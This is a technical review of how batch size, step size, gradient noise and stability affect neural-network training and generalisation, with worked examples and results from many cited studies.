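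Batch normalisation complicates all such comparisons. It rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and variance over the batch, so each example's gradient depends on the other examples. The derivation of g does not allow for this dependence. Changing the batch size also changes the loss that training minimises. Goyal and colleagues avoided changing the loss by computing the statistics over groups of 32 images at every batch size. Other researchers call this method ghost batch normalisation.

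### The ratio, flatness and accuracy

Jastrzębski and colleagues connected the ratio to flat minima. Near a one-weight minimum, noise raises the average loss by ηv/(4B). If the noise covariance equals the Hessian, v equals the curvature λ, and adding up all directions gives

average loss = (η/4B) × (trace of the Hessian)

for a minimum whose own loss is zero. If two runs end with the same average loss and one has twice the ratio η/B, its Hessian must have half the trace, so its minimum is flatter. The formula holds only close to a minimum, and it does not by itself explain how the weights got there.

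To test the connection, they trained four-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST with step sizes from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000. Across this grid, sharpness fell and accuracy on held-out images rose as the ratio increased. Runs with the same ratio had similar accuracy even when their batch sizes differed. The researchers did not identify a ratio above which accuracy fell, which is compatible with Smith and Le's peak if the whole grid lay below it.

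This may not be an effect of noise. Each run lasted 200 epochs, and the SDE time that passes in an epoch is proportional to η/B, so a run with ten times the ratio had more noise but also trained for ten times as long in SDE time. Most of the networks reached almost 100% training accuracy, which makes the difference in training time less of a concern, but the weights can keep moving after that point.

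Another experiment, in the longer version of the paper, deals with this better. Jastrzębski and colleagues replaced 25% or 50% of the MNIST training labels with random ones and trained for up to 1,000 epochs. They compared only networks that had memorised the random labels with at least 99.9% accuracy. Among these, networks trained at a higher ratio still did better on held-out images, whether the higher ratio came from a smaller batch or a larger step.

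They also checked the prediction that equal ratios give equal learning curves. When they raised the batch size for ResNet-56 from 50 to 500 on CIFAR-10, a tenfold increase in step size came closest to reproducing the original training curve. The square-root rule gave a worse match. The curves have to be plotted against epochs, because a batch ten times as large takes a tenth as many updates to cover the same data.

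### Growing the batch instead of shrinking the step

Training schedules usually reduce the step size in stages. If only g matters, an engineer could instead keep the step size fixed and increase the batch size by the same factor at each stage. Smith and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a wide ResNet, using ghost batches of 128. One schedule divided the step size by five at each stage, another multiplied the batch size by five, and a third began with a larger batch and then switched to smaller steps.

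The three training curves were almost identical when plotted against epochs, and so were the test accuracy curves. This held for SGD with and without momentum and for Adam. If the step size itself had needed to fall, the schedule that kept it constant should have done worse.

Smith and colleagues compare the falling noise to simulated annealing, a search method modeled on the slow cooling of metal. In their account, strong noise early in training moves the weights across a wide range of values, and weaker noise later lets them settle. The match between schedules fits this explanation, but it would also occur if the noise only had to fall for the loss to converge.

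Each time the batch grows, the number of updates per epoch falls. To save more updates, Smith and colleagues also started with larger steps, more momentum and larger batches. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the initial noise scales of their schedules are:

- η = 0.1, m = 0.9, B = 128: g ≈ 0.1 × 50,000/(128 × 0.1) ≈ 391
- η = 0.5, m = 0.9, B = 640: g ≈ 0.5 × 50,000/(640 × 0.1) ≈ 391
- η = 0.5, m = 0.98, B = 3,200: g ≈ 0.5 × 50,000/(3,200 × 0.02) ≈ 391

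All the schedules ran for the same number of epochs, about 200, and reduced the noise scale by a factor of five at each of three stages. Those that increased the batch size did so up to 5,120 images, then reduced the step size instead.

| Schedule | Initial η | m | Initial B | Updates | Test accuracy | Median of five more runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking step | 0.1 | 0.9 | 128 | About 80,000 | 94.3% | 94.3% |
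| Growing batch | 0.1 | 0.9 | 128 | About 29,000 | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| Growing batch, larger step | 0.5 | 0.9 | 640 | Under 6,500 | 94.5% | 94.2% |
| Growing batch, larger step, more momentum | 0.5 | 0.98 | 3,200 | Under 2,500 | 93.3% | 93.5% |

Cutting the number of updates from 80,000 to under 6,500 barely reduced test accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that large batches do worse simply because they get fewer updates, although the steps here were larger and the batch started small.

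The schedule with more momentum lost about a point, which Smith and colleagues attribute to the running total of past gradients. The total starts at zero and takes about 1/(1 − m) updates to build up, during which the steps are too small. This delay lasts B/(N(1 − m)) epochs, which is 0.03 for the first setting in the list, 0.13 for the next and 3.2 for the one with m = 0.98.

Old gradients take equally long to fade from the total. With m = 0.98 and a batch of 5,120, this takes about five epochs, so the weights keep moving in directions that suited an earlier part of the loss surface. Smith and colleagues expect this to do most harm at the points where the noise scale drops. They suggest extra epochs as a remedy but report no run that tests it. The 3.2 epochs lost at the start are a small part of 200, so the outdated gradients seem the likelier cause. The approximation for g is also less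 exact here because the batch is 6.4% of the training set. The full formula, which has N/B − 1 in place of N/B, gives 366 instead of 391.

On ImageNet, Smith and colleagues trained a larger network, Inception-ResNet-V2, with an initial batch size of 8,192 and a step size of 3. Two runs with a shrinking step reached 78.7% and 77.8% accuracy in about 14,000 updates. Two runs that instead raised the batch size to 81,920 at the first stage reached 78.1% and 76.8% in under 6,000 updates. The difference between the two methods is about as large as the difference between repeated runs. Two runs that raised the momentum coefficient to 0.975 and used batches of up to 65,536 reached 77.5% and 76.8% in under 2,500 updates.

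Other groups have also found that a change in batch size can replace all or part of a change in step size. In experiments by Jastrzębski and colleagues, cycling the step size up and down gave a test accuracy of 90.23%, cycling the batch size gave 90.24%, and a constant schedule gave 88.17%. Devarakonda, Naumov and Garland (2017), in *AdaBatch*, doubled the batch every 20 epochs while reducing the step size less than usual. For three kinds of network, test errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were within one percentage point of those with small fixed batches.

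*Seesaw* (Meterez, Morwani and colleagues, 2025) later proved that, for the simpler problem of linear regression with noisy data, halving the step size in SGD leads to the same excess error as doubling the batch size, up to a constant factor. Linear regression has a single basin, so this equivalence doesn't depend on noise helping the weights find a better minimum.

Meterez and colleagues derive a different rule for trading batch size against step size in methods like Adam, which divide the gradient by its typical size. A larger batch makes the gradient less noisy, which reduces this divisor and makes the steps larger. To imitate a halving of the step size, they therefore double the batch and also divide the step size by √2. Smith and colleagues had seen no difference with Adam on CIFAR-10 when they only increased the batch instead of reducing the step size, so the √2 correction may matter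 more in some settings than in others.

Some theory favours raising the step size and batch size together. Umeda and Iiduka (2024), in *Increasing Both Batch Size and Learning Rate Accelerates Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that doubling the batch at intervals while multiplying the step size by up to √2 reduces the gradient of the training loss faster than doubling the batch alone. The ratio η/B still falls under this schedule. The proof covers how fast training converges, not test accuracy.

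### Where the ratio stops governing training

Several experiments found where equal ratios stop giving equal results. Jastrzębski and colleagues started from η = 0.1 and B = 50 and multiplied both by the same factor. With 45,000 training examples, accuracy on held-out data was 90.4% at the start, 90.2% at seven times the original settings and 89.1% at thirteen times. With 12,000 examples, accuracy fell sooner, from 83.0% to 82.1% and then 69.3%, with large differences between runs. Jastrzębski and colleagues expected large steps to break the SDE approximation, and large batches from a small training set to break its statistical assumptions.

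Smith and colleagues report a similar limit. They tested initial step sizes from 0.1 to 3.2 and raised the batch size in proportion to the step size from one run to the next, so every run had the same initial noise scale. The main text describes the batch size as constant, but the appendix makes clear that it was constant only within each run. The fall in accuracy above a step size of about 0.4 therefore shows where the linear rule fails, not that a given batch size has a best step size.

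Their ImageNet results suggest the same thing. A ResNet-50 that began with batches of 8,192 and switched to 16,384 after 30 epochs reached 76.1% accuracy. One that used 16,384 from the start, with twice the initial step size, reached 75.0%. The initial ratio was the same in both runs, so the larger step probably caused the lower accuracy.

*On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent* (Sclocchi and Wyart, 2023) derives where such a limit should lie for a perceptron, a classifier that takes the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. When the temperature T = η/B is very low, the noise is negligible and SGD behaves like full-batch descent. At higher temperatures and with small batches, the temperature governs training, and the final length of the weight vector is proportional to T × N^γ. The exponent γ is larger for harder problems, in which more examples lie close to the boundary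 between the classes.

The weights start at zero, so the first update alone gives them a length proportional to η. If this length exceeds T × N^γ, the outcome depends mainly on the first step and is no longer governed by the temperature. Since η/T = B, this happens when B is larger than about N^γ. With γ = ½, a training set four times as large doubles the largest batch size at which the ratio η/B still governs the outcome. Sclocchi and Wyart found the same three regimes in deeper networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the batch-size limit also grew as a power of the training-set size.

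On ImageNet, more data made little difference to the limit on batch size. Goyal and colleagues repeated their experiment with 6.8 million images, about five times as many, and accuracy again began to suffer above a batch size of about 8,000. This doesn't directly contradict Smith and Le, whose rule would allow a batch five times as large at an unchanged step size, because Goyal and colleagues raised the step size along with the batch and could have reached the limit on step size first. The extra images also came from 4,000 additional categories, so the task changed too.

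## The view that large batches were undertrained and badly tuned

The accuracy gap may come from how researchers compared batch sizes rather than from gradient noise. In most early comparisons, large-batch runs made far fewer updates than small-batch runs and used step sizes that suited small batches or came from a fixed rule. On this view, a large batch with enough updates and its own tuned settings should do as well on new data as a small one.

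### Equal epochs, unequal updates

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 100 epochs process 5 million images. That takes about 39,000 updates at a batch size of 128 but only 1,000 updates at a batch size of 5,000, which Keskar and colleagues used for their large batches.

After 1,000 updates, training can be unfinished even if the gradients are exact. In a direction with a curvature of 0.01, a step size of 0.1 multiplies the distance to the minimum by 0.999 at each update. After 1,000 updates 37% of the distance remains, while after 39,000 almost none does. The linear scaling rule would make up for this with a step size 39 times as large, or 3.9. But if the curvature in some other direction is 1, any step size above 2 is unstable.

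Researchers still run comparisons with this problem. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian language models, compares batch sizes from 4 to 256, using the same number of examples and the same step size for each. Training with the smallest batch therefore took 64 times as many updates as training with the largest. It acknowledges that its results describe pairs of batch size and step size, not batch size alone.

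If networks trained with large batches are undertrained, they should also do worse on the training set. *A New Perspective for Understanding Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that networks trained with larger batches ended with a higher training loss. On Fashion-MNIST, switching from a large batch to a batch of 128 during training gave about the same test error as using 128 throughout. But the switch adds noise as well as updates, so the flat-minima view could also explain this result. In Keskar and colleagues' experiments, both batch sizes reached high training accuracy, so a shortage of updates would have to do harm that training accuracy doesn't show.

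### Distance and the logarithm of the number of updates

In *Train longer, generalize better*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) looked for such a hidden effect in how far the weights move from their starting values. They trained ResNet-44, a 44-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. Before the first cut in step size, this distance grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates at every batch size, but it grew fastest at a batch size of 128 and more slowly for larger batches.

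Logarithmic growth is very slow. If distance grows at the same rate in both runs, a run with 1,000 updates gets about two thirds as far as one with 39,000, since ln 1,000 is about 6.9 and ln 39,000 is about 10.6. Doubling the distance reached after 1,000 updates takes a million updates in total.

Hoffer and colleagues explain the logarithm by comparing the weights to a particle that wanders at random over rugged ground. On level ground, its distance from the start would grow as the square root of the number of steps, t. On rugged ground it has to cross barriers. In their model, the difference in loss between two points grows with the distance between them:

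average of (difference in loss)² ∝ distance^α

To travel a distance d, the particle must therefore cross barriers with a height of about d^(α/2). The time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height, so t is about exp(d^(α/2)). Solving for d gives

d ∝ (log t)^(2/α)

which is plain logarithmic growth when α = 2. To check this value, they moved the initial weights of ResNet-44 by random distances in 1,000 random directions. The typical change in loss was proportional to the distance, as α = 2 requires.

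They then argue that wide minima take longer to reach, because the weights must travel at least the width d of the minimum, which takes about exp(d) updates. They keep the flat-minima view's assumption that flat minima do better on new data, but argue that large batches fail to reach them because training makes too few updates.

In the published conference reviews of *Train longer, generalize better*, one reviewer doubted that the diffusion process implies anything about sharp or flat minima, and another called the link to random-walk theory very weak. Soudry and others soon found that the weights in logistic regression also grow as the logarithm of the number of updates if the classes are perfectly separable. The loss of this basic classifier has no barriers, so logarithmic growth is poor evidence for a rugged landscape.

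Hoffer and colleagues found that training longer at the high initial step size improved final accuracy, even when the error on held-out images had already levelled off. The improvement became visible only after the step size fell. This observation doesn't depend on the model. Training until the error stops improving, as Keskar and colleagues did, may therefore still be too short.

### How much of the gap each change closed

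Hoffer and colleagues made three changes to large-batch training, starting with the step size. They wanted the random part of each update to have the same variance as in small-batch training. For step size η and batch size B, that variance is proportional to η²/B, so multiplying B by k requires multiplying η by √k. A batch 32 times as large needs a step size about 5.7 times as large.

This square-root rule keeps the noise equal over the same number of updates, whereas the linear rule keeps it equal over the same number of epochs. In the earlier one-weight example, with a mean gradient of 2 and a variance of 5, four updates with B = 4 and η = 0.2 have the same total standard deviation (0.447) as four with B = 1 and η = 0.1. But the updates with B = 4 move the weight twice as far on average, by −1.6 instead of −0.8. Hoffer and colleagues regard this difference as negligible because the mean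 of an update was typically orders of magnitude smaller than its standard deviation.

They also restored the noise without changing the step size, by multiplying each example's gradient by a random number with mean 1 and variance proportional to B. The results were similar to those with the larger step. This counts against undertraining as the full explanation, because noise alone seems to have closed part of the gap, without more updates or a larger average step.

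The next change was ghost batch normalisation, which Goyal and colleagues also used. Hoffer and colleagues computed the normalisation statistics on groups of 128 images but still averaged the gradient over all 4,096. The estimated mean of a signal then varies as much as it would in a small batch. With 128 independent values, the typical error in the mean is about 9% of the signal's standard deviation, compared with 1.6% for 4,096. The case for this method is mostly empirical, since Hoffer and colleagues give no theory of why noisier statistics should help.

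Finally, they lengthened the schedule until the large batch made as many updates as the small one, which meant 32 times as many epochs for most of the networks. The table shows accuracy on held-out images. F1, C1 and C3 are designs from Keskar and colleagues, and the others are deeper convolutional networks. The large batch was 4,096 images, and the small batch was 128 (256 for the Wide ResNet). Each column also includes the changes to its left.

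| Network | Data | Small batch | Large batch | Larger step | Ghost normalisation | Equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | MNIST | 98.27% | 97.05% | 97.55% | 97.60% | 98.53% |
| C1 | CIFAR-10 | 87.80% | 83.95% | 86.15% | 86.4% | 88.20% |
| ResNet-44 | CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| VGG | CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 91.50% | 93.03% |
| C3 | CIFAR-100 | 61.25% | 51.50% | 57.38% | 57.5% | 63.20% |
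| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

The larger step closed 41% to 60% of the gap for five of the networks but only 16% for the Wide ResNet. Adding ghost batch normalisation raised the total to between 45% and 90%. When both batch sizes were trained for the same number of updates, the large batch did better than the small one on five networks and was 0.13 points behind on the Wide ResNet.

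One reviewer asked what longer training would achieve alone, but the table doesn't show this because the changes accumulate. The comparison also favored the large-batch runs, which processed up to 32 times as many images as the small-batch runs. The table does establish that a batch of 4,096 can match an ordinary small-batch recipe. It also counts against a strict form of the single-ratio view, because most of the large-batch runs lost no accuracy even though the square-root rule made their η/B less than a fifth of its small-batch value.

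### Tuning every batch size separately

Hoffer and colleagues took their step sizes from a formula, but Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, searched for the best settings at each batch size. They trained 168,160 models on 35 workloads, each a combination of a dataset, a network and a training algorithm. The datasets ranged from 45,000 images to about 26 billion sentences. The algorithms were plain SGD, SGD with momentum and a variant called Nesterov momentum.

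For most workloads, they ran 100 trials at every batch size, varying the step size, the momentum coefficient and, where the step size fell during training, its schedule. If the best trial lay near the edge of the range, they searched a new range. They then counted how many updates the best trial needed to reach a fixed target error on held-out data.

The curve of updates against batch size had the same three-part shape on every workload. At small batch sizes, doubling the batch halved the number of updates, which Shallue and colleagues call perfect scaling. Then each doubling reduced the number by less, and eventually larger batches didn't reduce it at all. Depending on the workload, perfect scaling ended at batch sizes from 16 to 8,192, and the reductions stopped between about 512 and 65,536. The number of updates never rose as the batch grew.

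A bound from optimisation theory, which Shallue and colleagues quote, helps to explain the shape. It applies to convex losses, which have a single valley, and to a form of SGD with momentum. After T updates, the loss exceeds its minimum by at most about

H/T² + L/√(TB)

where H limits the curvature and L limits the size of the gradients. Suppose both are 1 and the target is 0.01. The bound then requires about 10,000 updates at a batch size of 1, 102 at a batch size of 100, and 12 at a batch size of 10,000. It never allows fewer than 10, because H/T² doesn't depend on B. A larger batch can only remove noise, and once there is little noise left, the curvature sets the pace.

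The curve also shows why a comparison at equal epochs favours small batches. With the number of epochs fixed, doubling the batch size halves the number of updates, so the larger batch can match the smaller one only while scaling is perfect. Masters and Luschi had found that the test accuracy of ResNet-8, a small image network, fell on CIFAR-10 once the batch size exceeded 16. Shallue and colleagues confirmed that perfect scaling ends at 16 for this network with plain SGD, but found that it continues to 256 with Nesterov momentum. The batch size at which harm seemed to begin therefore depended on the training algorithm. Comparisons at equal numbers of updates favour large batches instead, because training with them uses more examples.

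To reduce the influence of the training budget, Shallue and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for up to 25 hours per trial. Runs with small batches made millions of updates, and runs with large batches went through thousands of epochs. The best errors at different batch sizes were so close that the differences could be due to chance. A language model kept improving for as long as it was practical to train it, so its lowest error came from the runs that used the most computation. Across all the workloads, Shallue and colleagues found no evidence that larger batches degrade performance on new data.

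This conclusion is limited because most of the experiments tested only whether a batch size could reach a chosen target. On ImageNet the target error was 25%, while Goyal and colleagues reached 23.6% with a batch of 256. Large batches could have lowered the best achievable accuracy by a percentage point and still reached the target. The comparison also used the best trial at each batch size, and batch sizes that missed the target, usually large ones, got another tuning search.

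### Step sizes that follow neither rule

The best step sizes in these searches did not consistently follow either the linear or the square-root rule. Shallue and colleagues compared values of η/(1 − m), which accounts for momentum. The best value usually rose with the batch size, but at different rates on different workloads, and it sometimes fell for larger batches. For the Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, increasing the momentum coefficient while holding or lowering η worked best. The best settings were those that reached the target in the fewest updates, so they are evidence about training speed more than about final test accuracy.

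Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, also found no general rule for adjusting the settings of Muon, a newer training algorithm that evens out the strength of each update across directions, to the batch size. They tested more than 200 rules. For a language model, the best overall rule left the step sizes unchanged and increased weight decay, a steady shrinking of the weights, in proportion to the batch size. For an image network, the best rule scaled the step sizes with the square root of the batch size.

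Dang and colleagues analyse a simplified algorithm in which every update moves a weight by about η and only the direction depends on the estimated gradient. If the estimate is mostly noise, the direction is nearly random, and a batch four times as large doubles the average movement per update. There are a quarter as many updates per epoch, so η has to double for the weight to move the same distance, as in the square-root rule. If the estimate is reliable, a larger batch can't improve the direction, and η has to quadruple, as in the linear rule. A network usually has some directions with noisy estimates and others with reliable ones, so no single rule suits all of them.

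Poor tuning also hurts large batches more than small ones. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) tested Adam at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096. With a batch size of 1, every step size tested gave a nearly optimal loss, while at large batch sizes the loss rose sharply as the step size moved away from its best value. An experimenter who doesn't search carefully at each batch size will therefore tend to underrate large batches.

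Better tuning has since raised one apparent limit on batch size. Goyal and colleagues' error on ImageNet rose to 24.79% at a batch size of 16,384, after 90 epochs. In *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check*, Nado, Shallue and colleagues (2021) trained a slightly different version of the same network with twice that batch size for only 64 epochs. After a new search over the step size, momentum, schedule and regularisation, Nesterov momentum reached a median accuracy of 75.97% (24.03% error). This matched LARS, an algorithm designed for large batches. The error is still about 0.4 percentage points above the 23.60% of Goyal and colleagues' small-batch runs, which trained for more epochs.

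### Why earlier papers disagreed

Shallue et al. reviewed earlier papers and found that differences in training budgets and tuning could explain many of their disagreements. Goyal et al. and Devarakonda et al. compared batch sizes at equal epochs and used the linear rule. Hoffer et al. used equal updates and the square-root rule. Keskar et al. set no budget but kept the step size unchanged. Each of these choices favors the batch size at which the experimenters first tuned their settings, and sizes near it.

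Batch normalisation may also account for part of the gap in test accuracy that Keskar and colleagues found between small-batch and large-batch training. Their networks used it, presumably with statistics from the whole batch, so small-batch and large-batch training minimised different losses. Hoffer and colleagues closed part of the gap in their own experiments with ghost batch normalisation.

One result in the survey is harder to attribute to poor tuning. In 2015, Breuel trained networks on MNIST with a range of step sizes and momentum values. Larger batches still gave worse results for fully connected and convolutional networks, though not for LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences. The size of the effect depended on the activation function, the formula that turns a unit's input into its output.

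### Replacing the lost noise

The strongest concession to the noise-based views comes from Shallue and colleagues' own ImageNet runs. At batch sizes above 16,384, ResNet-50 could not reach the target error within the training budget until they added label smoothing. This method discourages overconfident answers by training the network to assign, for example, about 90% probability to the correct class instead of 100%. It reduced the error by up to one percentage point at large batch sizes and had no apparent effect at small ones.

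The training curves showed that large batches had been overfitting and that label smoothing reduced the overfitting. More updates or a better step size alone would not obviously have fixed this. Shallue and colleagues and Nado and colleagues all accept that the noise from small batches can act as regularisation. Shallue and colleagues argue that other methods can replace it, but finding one took some effort, because a stronger L2 penalty and Gaussian noise added to the gradients had both failed.

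Google attaches the same condition to the advice in its guide to tuning neural networks. It advises engineers to choose the batch size for training speed and not to tune it for accuracy. According to the guide, any batch size should be able to reach the same final performance if the optimiser's settings and the regularisation are well tuned and training makes enough updates.

Proponents of the undertraining view accept the weakest version of the claim, that each batch size has its own best step size, and use it to explain why untuned comparisons are misleading. They deny that the best step size always grows in proportion to the batch size and that good test accuracy requires gradient noise. They do not dispute that noise can improve accuracy when other regularisation is weak.

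The results hardest to explain on this view come from experiments that used the same number of updates for every batch size. In Smith and Le's experiments on MNIST, full-batch training still did worse than small-batch training, but they used one step size for every batch size and no regularisation, so poor tuning could be the cause. Poor tuning is less likely to explain the later results of Smith, Elsen and De, who searched for the best step size at each batch size and still found that accuracy fell at very large ones.

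## The view that large steps help by themselves

Besides adding noise or speeding up training, a larger step size could change which minimum training reaches. This could happen even if every gradient is exact, so noise may play no part in the benefit. Training with large steps can't settle where the curvature is too high, and taking finite steps instead of descending continuously acts like adding a penalty to the loss.

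### Minima that a large step cannot reach

Gradient descent without noise converges on the loss ½λx² only if the step size η is below 2/λ, because each step multiplies the weight x by 1 − ηλ. If the curvature λ is 20, the step size must be below 0.1. At η = 0.09 the factor is −0.8, so each step carries the weight past the minimum but leaves it closer, and after ten steps about 11% of the original distance remains. At η = 0.11 the factor is −1.2, and after ten steps the weight is more than six times as far from the minimum as at the start.

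In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) add a second direction, with a curvature of 1, to this example. At η = 0.11, descent converges along this shallow direction but diverges along the steep one, so it diverges overall.

Nar and Sastry (2018), in *Step Size Matters in Deep Learning*, used the limit to work out which minima training can find. One example is the function (x² + 1)(x − 1)²(x − 2)², which has its minimum value of zero at both x = 1 and x = 2. The curvature is 4 at x = 1 and 10 at x = 2, so gradient descent can settle at the first only with steps below 0.5 and at the second only with steps below 0.2. If a run without noise starts at a random point, uses a step size of 0.3 and converges to a minimum, that minimum is therefore almost certainly x = 1, the flatter of the two.

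A flatter minimum can give the same predictions as a sharper one. For example, if a network's layers only multiply their inputs by matrices, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's can change the curvature but not the output. But Nar and Sastry showed that in such networks, even the flattest choice of weights has a curvature that grows with how strongly the whole network stretches its inputs. With two layers, a squared-error loss and suitably standardised inputs, training can converge at step size η only if the largest stretch is at most 1/η. A step size of 0.1 thus excludes every solution that stretches some input more than tenfold, regardless of how much each layer contributes. Whether this improves test accuracy depends on whether the correct function also stays within that limit.

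Momentum can help distinguish this view from the single-ratio view. In the noise scale, a momentum coefficient m of 0.9 is equivalent to a tenfold increase in the step size η. A larger step size lowers the curvature limit for stability, but Cohen and colleagues proved that ordinary momentum raises it from 2/η to (2 + 2m)/η, which is 3.8/η for m = 0.9. At a fixed η, adding momentum should favour flatter minima if noise determines which minima training reaches, but it permits minima almost twice as sharp if stability does.

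### The edge of stability

The limit matters in practice because networks usually reach it in full-batch training, as Cohen and colleagues found. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a step size of 2/600, which allows a sharpness of up to 600, the sharpness rose almost throughout training without reaching the limit. They call this rise progressive sharpening and do not know why it happens.

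They then trained the same network with a step size of 0.01, for which the limit is 200. Once the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, further each time, as they would on a quadratic loss. After about 215 updates the swings were large enough to make the loss jump. But training did not diverge, and the loss soon fell again and continued to fall unevenly, while the sharpness stayed at or slightly above 200. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

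In another run they waited until the sharpness had levelled off at 200 and then cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at about 300, so the larger step size had been holding it down.

The effect can be very large. Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 along a nearly continuous path of descent, and its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the stability limit throughout would require a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 updates. With a step size of 0.16, for which the limit is 12.5, the network finished training in 329 updates.

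A quadratic loss can't explain why the swings stop growing, because its curvature is the same everywhere. Damian and colleagues (2023) argue that wide swings across a valley also push the weights along it, towards places where the valley is less steep. This push grows with the square of the swing. When the sharpness drops below 2/η, the swings shrink, the push weakens, and progressive sharpening resumes. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* builds on this account. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function that behaves this way and proves why its final sharpness lies just below 2/η.

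Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern in fully connected and convolutional networks, and in a Transformer trained on text. Sharpening was weaker in very wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, sharpness typically fell at the end of training, so the final minimum can be flatter than the limit requires. The evidence that step size controls sharpness in training without gradient noise is strong, but Cohen and colleagues explicitly make no claim that this sharpness is related to performance on new data.

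### The same edge with random batches

With small batches, the largest eigenvalue of the full-batch Hessian settles below 2/η, or doesn't settle at all. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, argue that it is the wrong quantity to watch, because each update responds to the loss on its own batch. That loss has its own gradient g and its own Hessian H. They define

batch sharpness = average of gᵀHg / average of ‖g‖²

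where both averages run over the possible batches. The numerator measures how steeply each batch's loss curves along the direction of its own update, and batches with large gradients count for more.

Suppose a model has one weight and two equally likely batches, whose losses have curvatures of 10 and 30 and share a minimum. The full-batch curvature is 20. At a distance of 1 from the minimum, the gradients are 10 and 30, so the batch sharpness is (10 × 100 + 30 × 900)/(100 + 900) = 28. If batch sharpness must stay at or below 2/η, the full-batch sharpness in this example can't exceed about 70% of that limit.

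The threshold of 2/η comes from the change an update makes to the loss on its own batch. For a quadratic loss, this change is −η‖g‖² + ½η²gᵀHg. Its average over batches is negative only if the batch sharpness is below 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano also proved that SGD becomes unstable when batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than a small margin.

In their experiments on CIFAR-10, batch sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed there at every batch size, while full-batch sharpness levelled off at a lower value, which was lowest for the smallest batches. Reducing the batch size partway through training made the loss spike, after which batch sharpness returned to 2/η and full-batch sharpness fell. Full-batch sharpness had been below 2/η before the change, so it can't have caused the instability. Cutting the step size partway through training started a new round of sharpening, but full-batch sharpness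 ended lower than in a run that had used the small step from the start, so the early period of large steps had a lasting effect.

The loss curve can be uneven before training reaches this edge. SGD with a fixed step size always oscillates around a minimum, however flat, because the minimum differs from batch to batch. Before the edge, a larger step only widens this oscillation, but at the edge it moves the weights into another region. Andreyev and Beneventano found oscillation caused by batch differences through most of training, and the kind seen at the edge only after batch sharpness had reached 2/η.

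The experiments covered only image classification with plain SGD, mostly at a fixed step size, and they do not establish whether the effect improves accuracy.

### How much noise lowers the sharpness

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* derives how far below the edge the full-batch sharpness should settle. Let x be the displacement along the steepest direction and y the difference between the sharpness and 2/η. Near the edge, one update does roughly this:

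- x becomes −(1 + ηy)x plus a random error with variance η²σ²
- y changes by η(α − ½βx²)

Here α is the rate of progressive sharpening, β the strength of the push towards flatter places, and σ² the variance of the gradient noise along the steepest direction. For y to hold steady, the average of x² must be 2α/β, with or without noise. In full-batch descent, instability alone has to sustain swings of that size, so the sharpness stays at about 2/η. Noise supplies part of the swing. For the average of x² to stay the same, the factor 1 + ηy must then be slightly below 1, which means that y is negative. Solving for y gives

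sharpness ≈ 2/η − ηβσ²/(4α)

Since σ² is proportional to 1/B, the gap should be too.

To test the formula, the researchers trained a fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01, where the limit is 200. Sharpness settled at 207.8 with the full batch, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. If the gap followed a 1/B law, a log-log plot of the gap against batch size would have a slope of −1. The fitted slope was −1.27, so halving the batch size multiplied the gap by about 2.4 instead of 2. The gap was much larger in a convolutional network, where sharpness was about 202 with the full batch and 131 with batches of 50.

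The measured noise variance also fell faster than 1/B, with a slope of −1.21. A small part of this is due to drawing batches without repeats from only 5,000 images, which reduces the variance by a fifth at a batch size of 1,000 and would alone give a slope of about −1.07. The rest may arise because runs with different batch sizes end at different weights, where the gradients vary by different amounts.

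Andreyev and Beneventano had looked for such a power law across several networks and step sizes and found none. They measured the gap from 2/η, while the 2026 experiments measured it from the sharpness of the full-batch run. The fully connected network has no gap from 2/η at a batch size of 1,000, because its sharpness of 207.4 is above the 2/η value of 200. The 2026 fit also covers only five batch sizes in one kind of network. Its formula includes only the noise in the gradient, yet when Andreyev and Beneventano added Gaussian noise to full-batch descent, the sharpness still rose to 2/η. The 1/B law is therefore a reasonable approximation for some networks, but it is not an established rule.

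These numbers are also evidence against using the ratio η/B to predict sharpness. At η = 0.01 and B = 1,000, halving the batch doubles the ratio but lowers the sharpness by less than one point on the fitted line. Doubling the step size also doubles the ratio, but it lowers the stability limit from 200 to 100.

### A penalty hidden in the step

Steps well below the stability limit can also change where training ends. If the steps were infinitely small, the weights would follow the slope of the loss continuously. A finite step goes straight ahead while the slope changes under it, so it lands slightly off that path. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, asked what loss would have a continuous path running through the points that full-batch descent actually visits. To a close approximation, it is

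modified loss = L + (η/4) × ‖∇L‖²

where L is the training loss and ‖∇L‖² is the sum of its squared slopes. Descent with finite steps thus behaves as if someone had added a penalty on steep places, with a strength proportional to the step size.

For L = ½x² and η = 0.1, one step takes the weight to 0.9 times its starting value. Continuous descent on L for the same length of time takes it to 0.9048 times that value. The modified loss has a curvature of 1.05, and continuous descent on it takes the weight to 0.9003, which is about fifteen times closer to the result of the real step.

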